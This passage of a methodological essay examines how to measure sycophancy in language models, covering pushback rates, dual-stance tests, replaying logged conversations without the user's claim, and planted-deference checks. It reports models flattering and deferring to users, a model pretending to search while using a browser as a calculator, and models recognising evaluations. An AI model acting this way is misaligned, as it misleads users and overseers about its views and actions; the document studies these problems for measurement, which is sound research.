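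Anthropic also reports a rate of 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they did not. Pushback may well cause some of this difference, but users who push back may also tell more one-sided stories. The classifier also checked whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, a criterion Claude could fail only if the user pushed back.

The amount of pushback explains little of the high sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21 percent of them, compared with an average of 15 percent in other domains. If the rates of 18 percent with pushback and 9 percent without it applied everywhere, about 11 percent of relationship conversations would be sycophantic, not 25 percent. Most of the difference must come from something else about these conversations or from how Claude responds to pushback in them.

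Rates also depend heavily on which conversations researchers collect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages and claimed that other people admired the user in 3.6 percent. Since these logs come from people who experienced delusional spirals, they are weak evidence about ordinary use. The study also counts flattery, and a chatbot can flatter someone without adopting anyone's answer.

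Simulated users let researchers vary the user's opinion. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Another language model played a user who was neutral, agreed with a claim or disagreed with it. A third model judged the assistant's position after five turns. The median rate of sycophancy was 50 percent when the user asked for the assistant's opinion and 79 percent when the user argued for a side without asking. However, the arguing users presented facts and examples, so some assistants may have changed position because of the evidence. The simulated users also adapted to each reply, so the conversations differed in more than the user's opinion.

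*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) uses a simpler design, in which a user takes each side of a topic in 20 trials. Under the two-class mixture, the two agreement rates limit λ without a neutral run. λ is at most the lower rate, because a model that follows the user always agrees, and at least the sum of the rates minus 100 percent, because a model answering independently cannot agree with both sides. The last column applies these limits to the published rates.

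| Topic | Agreed with one side (%) | Agreed with the other side (%) | Following share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| City or country | 90 | 90 | 80–90 |
| Remote work | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Vegetarianism | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape of the earth | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Testing both sides showed that the model agreed with almost anyone about pets but had a preferred answer on remote work. Testing only one side would have made it look equally deferential about cats and remote work. With only 20 trials per side, each rate could easily be off by 10 points or more. The calculation also assumes that a model follows both sides equally often.

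It also assumes that a model never moves away from the user, but Ben Natan and Tsur found that this can happen. In their bets between a user and a friend, the user was right half the time, so an unbiased model should have named the user the winner in 50 percent of runs. Averaged over four prompt versions, Gemini named the user in 56 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 53 percent, but Mistral Large did so in 45 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 43 percent. For Claude, the mixture would require a λ of −14 percent, which is impossible. Claude and Mistral stopped leaning against the user when the friend had no bet to lose.

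### Replaying a conversation without the user's claim

An experimenter can create the missing neutral run by *replay*, which means deleting the user's claim from a logged conversation and generating the reply again. This measures how often the model's replies match real users' opinions when those opinions have been removed. In the invented log, replay would show whether the baseline was 62 percent, 75 percent or something else, without any assumption about overlapping errors.

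OpenAI has used replay on a large scale for a different purpose, predicting a model's safety before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, kept the beginnings of logged ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply. They drew on about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, not including sycophancy. They did not change the users' claims.

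The results from Williams and colleagues show why the experimenter should regenerate the reply both with and without the claim. For example, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. Comparing a logged reply with a regenerated one would mix such differences with the effect of the claim. If both replies come from the replay system, the differences should largely cancel out.

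Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9 percent of conversations from every traditional evaluation but only 5.4 percent of real ones. It flagged replayed conversations at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones. A deference experiment built from exam questions would probably be easy to recognise too, and one built by editing real messages could introduce new signs of a test.

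The closest published design to removing a claim comes from *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, a study of people learning board games. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) edited single messages from real conversations and kept the earlier turns, the board and the assistant the same. For example, they removed a player's suggestion by changing "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" The share of replies in which the assistant named the best move rose from 46 to 94 percent.

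This result reveals a problem for replay, because removing a suggestion can change what kind of reply the user gets as well as which answer it contains. With the suggestion in place, more than half of the replies did not name a best move, so they would have had no answer to compare. The result does not measure deference, since the researchers had given the assistant the best move in advance.

### What replay cannot remove

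Many opinions can't be removed from a question without changing what it asks. If someone asks how to cope with a partner who is gaslighting them, deleting the claim of gaslighting leaves almost no question. Rewording it as "How should I respond to my partner's behaviour?" asks for something else. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice items with matched versions, in which the question stays the same and only the opinion is made neutral. A replay study would have to leave out conversations that can't be paired this way, so its estimate would not cover them.

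Earlier turns can also influence the reply. Duszenko and colleagues found that adding a wrong suggestion to a single question did not reliably produce sycophancy, so they had users first describe personal stakes or doubts over several turns. Chen and colleagues found higher rates of sycophancy in all three of their models when users gave opinions over several rounds instead of one. Deleting only the final claim leaves the influence of earlier turns in place, so the test measures only the effect of that claim in that conversation, which may be small if the model has already taken the user's side.

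An experimenter could instead regenerate the whole conversation. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a method that copies the user's turns and has a model rewrite every assistant turn. But the recorded user was replying to different messages. In 16 to 20 percent of assistant turns, the researchers had to instruct the model to produce the same kind of turn as the record, such as a question instead of a tool call. Removing an early opinion would probably make the conversation diverge further from the record, and nobody knows what the user would have said next.

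The size of such effects varies widely. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, who averaged 90 requests each. They then gave five models ten stories in which the narrator had behaved badly, with and without a student's conversation history. Without the history, the share of replies that failed to suggest any wrongdoing ranged from 30 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 73 percent (GPT 4.1 Mini). Adding the history raised this share by 25 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout but only 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.

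Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised Llama's rate by 15 points, so much of its increase did not depend on the particular student. Deleting the whole history would therefore mix the effect of a long prompt with the effect of what the user had said. Replacing the history with unrelated text of the same length would be a better control.

A log may also leave out private context that was in the prompt. When Jain and colleagues replaced the conversations with a short memory profile of the student and an instruction to personalise the reply, Claude's rate rose by 33 points and Gemini's by 45. A replay without the profile would miss this influence. Other context never reaches the prompt. A nurse who says a rash looks infectious has seen the rash, so deleting her claim removes evidence as well as an opinion.

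Researchers outside the AI companies have less suitable logs. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private logs. WildChat also averages only 2.5 turns per user, as Jain and colleagues note, so it is poor for studying influence that builds up over weeks.

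### A test with planted deference

One way to check an estimate of λ is to apply the method to data with a known amount of planted deference. The experimenter collects neutral answers, gives each question a cued option, and replaces a random 30 percent of the answers with that option. Some of the replaced answers will already have matched the cued option. Unlike in a real experiment, the experimenter knows which ones these are, so the true following share is exactly 30 percent. An analyst who doesn't know this figure then tries to estimate it.

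The test becomes informative when the planted data break the method's assumptions. The table shows the estimates three methods would give, with unlimited data, in an invented test based on the yes-or-no log. The first method uses only the logged replies and assumes that 62 percent of them would match the user without deference. The second uses the overall match rates in neutral and cued runs. The third applies the same formula to each question separately and averages the results.

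| What the experimenter plants | True share copied (%) | Logs only (%) | Overall rates (%) | Each question separately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying on 30% of answers, independent errors | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Copying on 30% of answers, overlapping errors | 30 | 54 | 30 | 30 |
| Copying on 60% of answers to half the questions, overlapping errors | 30 | 66 | 48 | 30 |
| A cue that triples the odds of its option, overlapping errors | 0 | 71 | 56 | 59 |

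In the last three rows, the model would match the user on 75 percent of questions if it never deferred. Its neutral match rate is 90 percent on half of the questions and 60 percent on the other half. In the third row, the model copies the user only on the half with the 60 percent rate. The estimate from the overall rates is then too high, because the model copies more on the questions where it would agree less by itself.

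The third row would also mislead an analyst who had several cued runs of each question but no neutral ones. The cued match rate is 90 percent on the questions without copying and 84 percent on those with it. A two-class model could recover both rates from enough data, but an analyst who took the higher rate as a sign of deference would mistake the questions without copying for those with it.

All three methods fail in the last row because they count any rise in agreement as copying. The experiment still measures the cue's average effect correctly, at 14 percentage points (from 75 to 89 percent). To detect the failure, the analyst would have to compare questions with different neutral rates, as with the word choices that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested.

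No published study appears to have planted a known share of deferred answers and tested whether a class model could recover it. In one of the closest examples, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people talked to chatbots that researchers had prompted to be either high or low in sycophancy. In conversations about moral questions, participants rated the high-sycophancy chatbot 4.36 on average for uncritical agreement and the low-sycophancy one 2.39. The scale can therefore distinguish strong sycophancy from weak, but nobody knew what share of either chatbot's replies came from following the user.

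*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes planted agreement with known labels. A user makes a true or false claim, and the assistant gives the same fixed reply either way, such as "Yes, that's right." The researchers label agreement with a false claim as sycophantic. Because they wrote the replies, the label depends only on whether the user was wrong, so these examples can't test whether a method distinguishes a copied answer from an independent one.

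If the experimenter replaces only the final answer, the written reasoning will still support the original one, and the model's internal activity will contain no trace of following anyone. The test therefore works only for methods that use answers alone. To test other indicators, the experimenter would have to make a model actually follow the user on chosen questions, perhaps by instructing it to, but a detector might then recognise only the instruction.

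### Runs, uncertainty and the question answered

The table compares a class model with an experiment that uses neutral and cued runs.

| | Class model | Neutral and cued runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | The number of classes is right, indicators are independent within each class, and one class represents deference | The prompts differ only in the cue; estimating λ also requires the copying assumptions |
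| Data needed | Usually three indicators or three runs per item for two classes | One run of each kind per question for the average effect, more for each question's own rates |
| Uncertainty | Small if the classes differ greatly, very large if they are similar | About 1.9 points for λ with 1,000 runs of each kind |
| Transfer to deployment | Can use real logs directly | Depends on how closely the prompts resemble real use; replay helps |
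| Question answered | How common is each hidden class? | How much does the cue change the answers? |

The 1.9 points are the standard error of λ when 1,000 independent neutral runs give the cued option 10 percent of the time and 1,000 independent cued runs give it 40 percent of the time. The variance of the estimate is approximately

P1(1 − P1) ÷ [n(1 − P0)²] + (1 − P1)²P0(1 − P0) ÷ [n(1 − P0)⁴]

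With n = 1,000, this is 0.00035, and its square root is 0.019. The estimate of λ is 33 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 30 to 37.

A class model can be just as precise when its classes differ greatly. In the earlier example with rates of 90 and 10 percent, running each of 1,000 questions three times with the cue would give an estimate of the share of high-rate questions with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

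The standard error also leaves out any error in the assumptions. With 75 percent agreement, the standard error of λ would be about 3.6 percentage points for 1,000 logged conversations and about 0.1 points for a million, if we knew errors were independent. If errors might overlap, λ could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, even with a million conversations.

Replaying a small sample would help far more than collecting more logs. Suppose an experimenter removes the claim from 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, regenerates the replies, and finds that the model agrees with the user 62 percent of the time. Combined with a very large log, this would give an estimate of 34 percent for λ, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, if the replayed replies resemble those of the real product. The experimenter could check this by regenerating the same 1,000 replies with the claim left in. The model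 should then agree with users about 75 percent of the time, as it does in the log.
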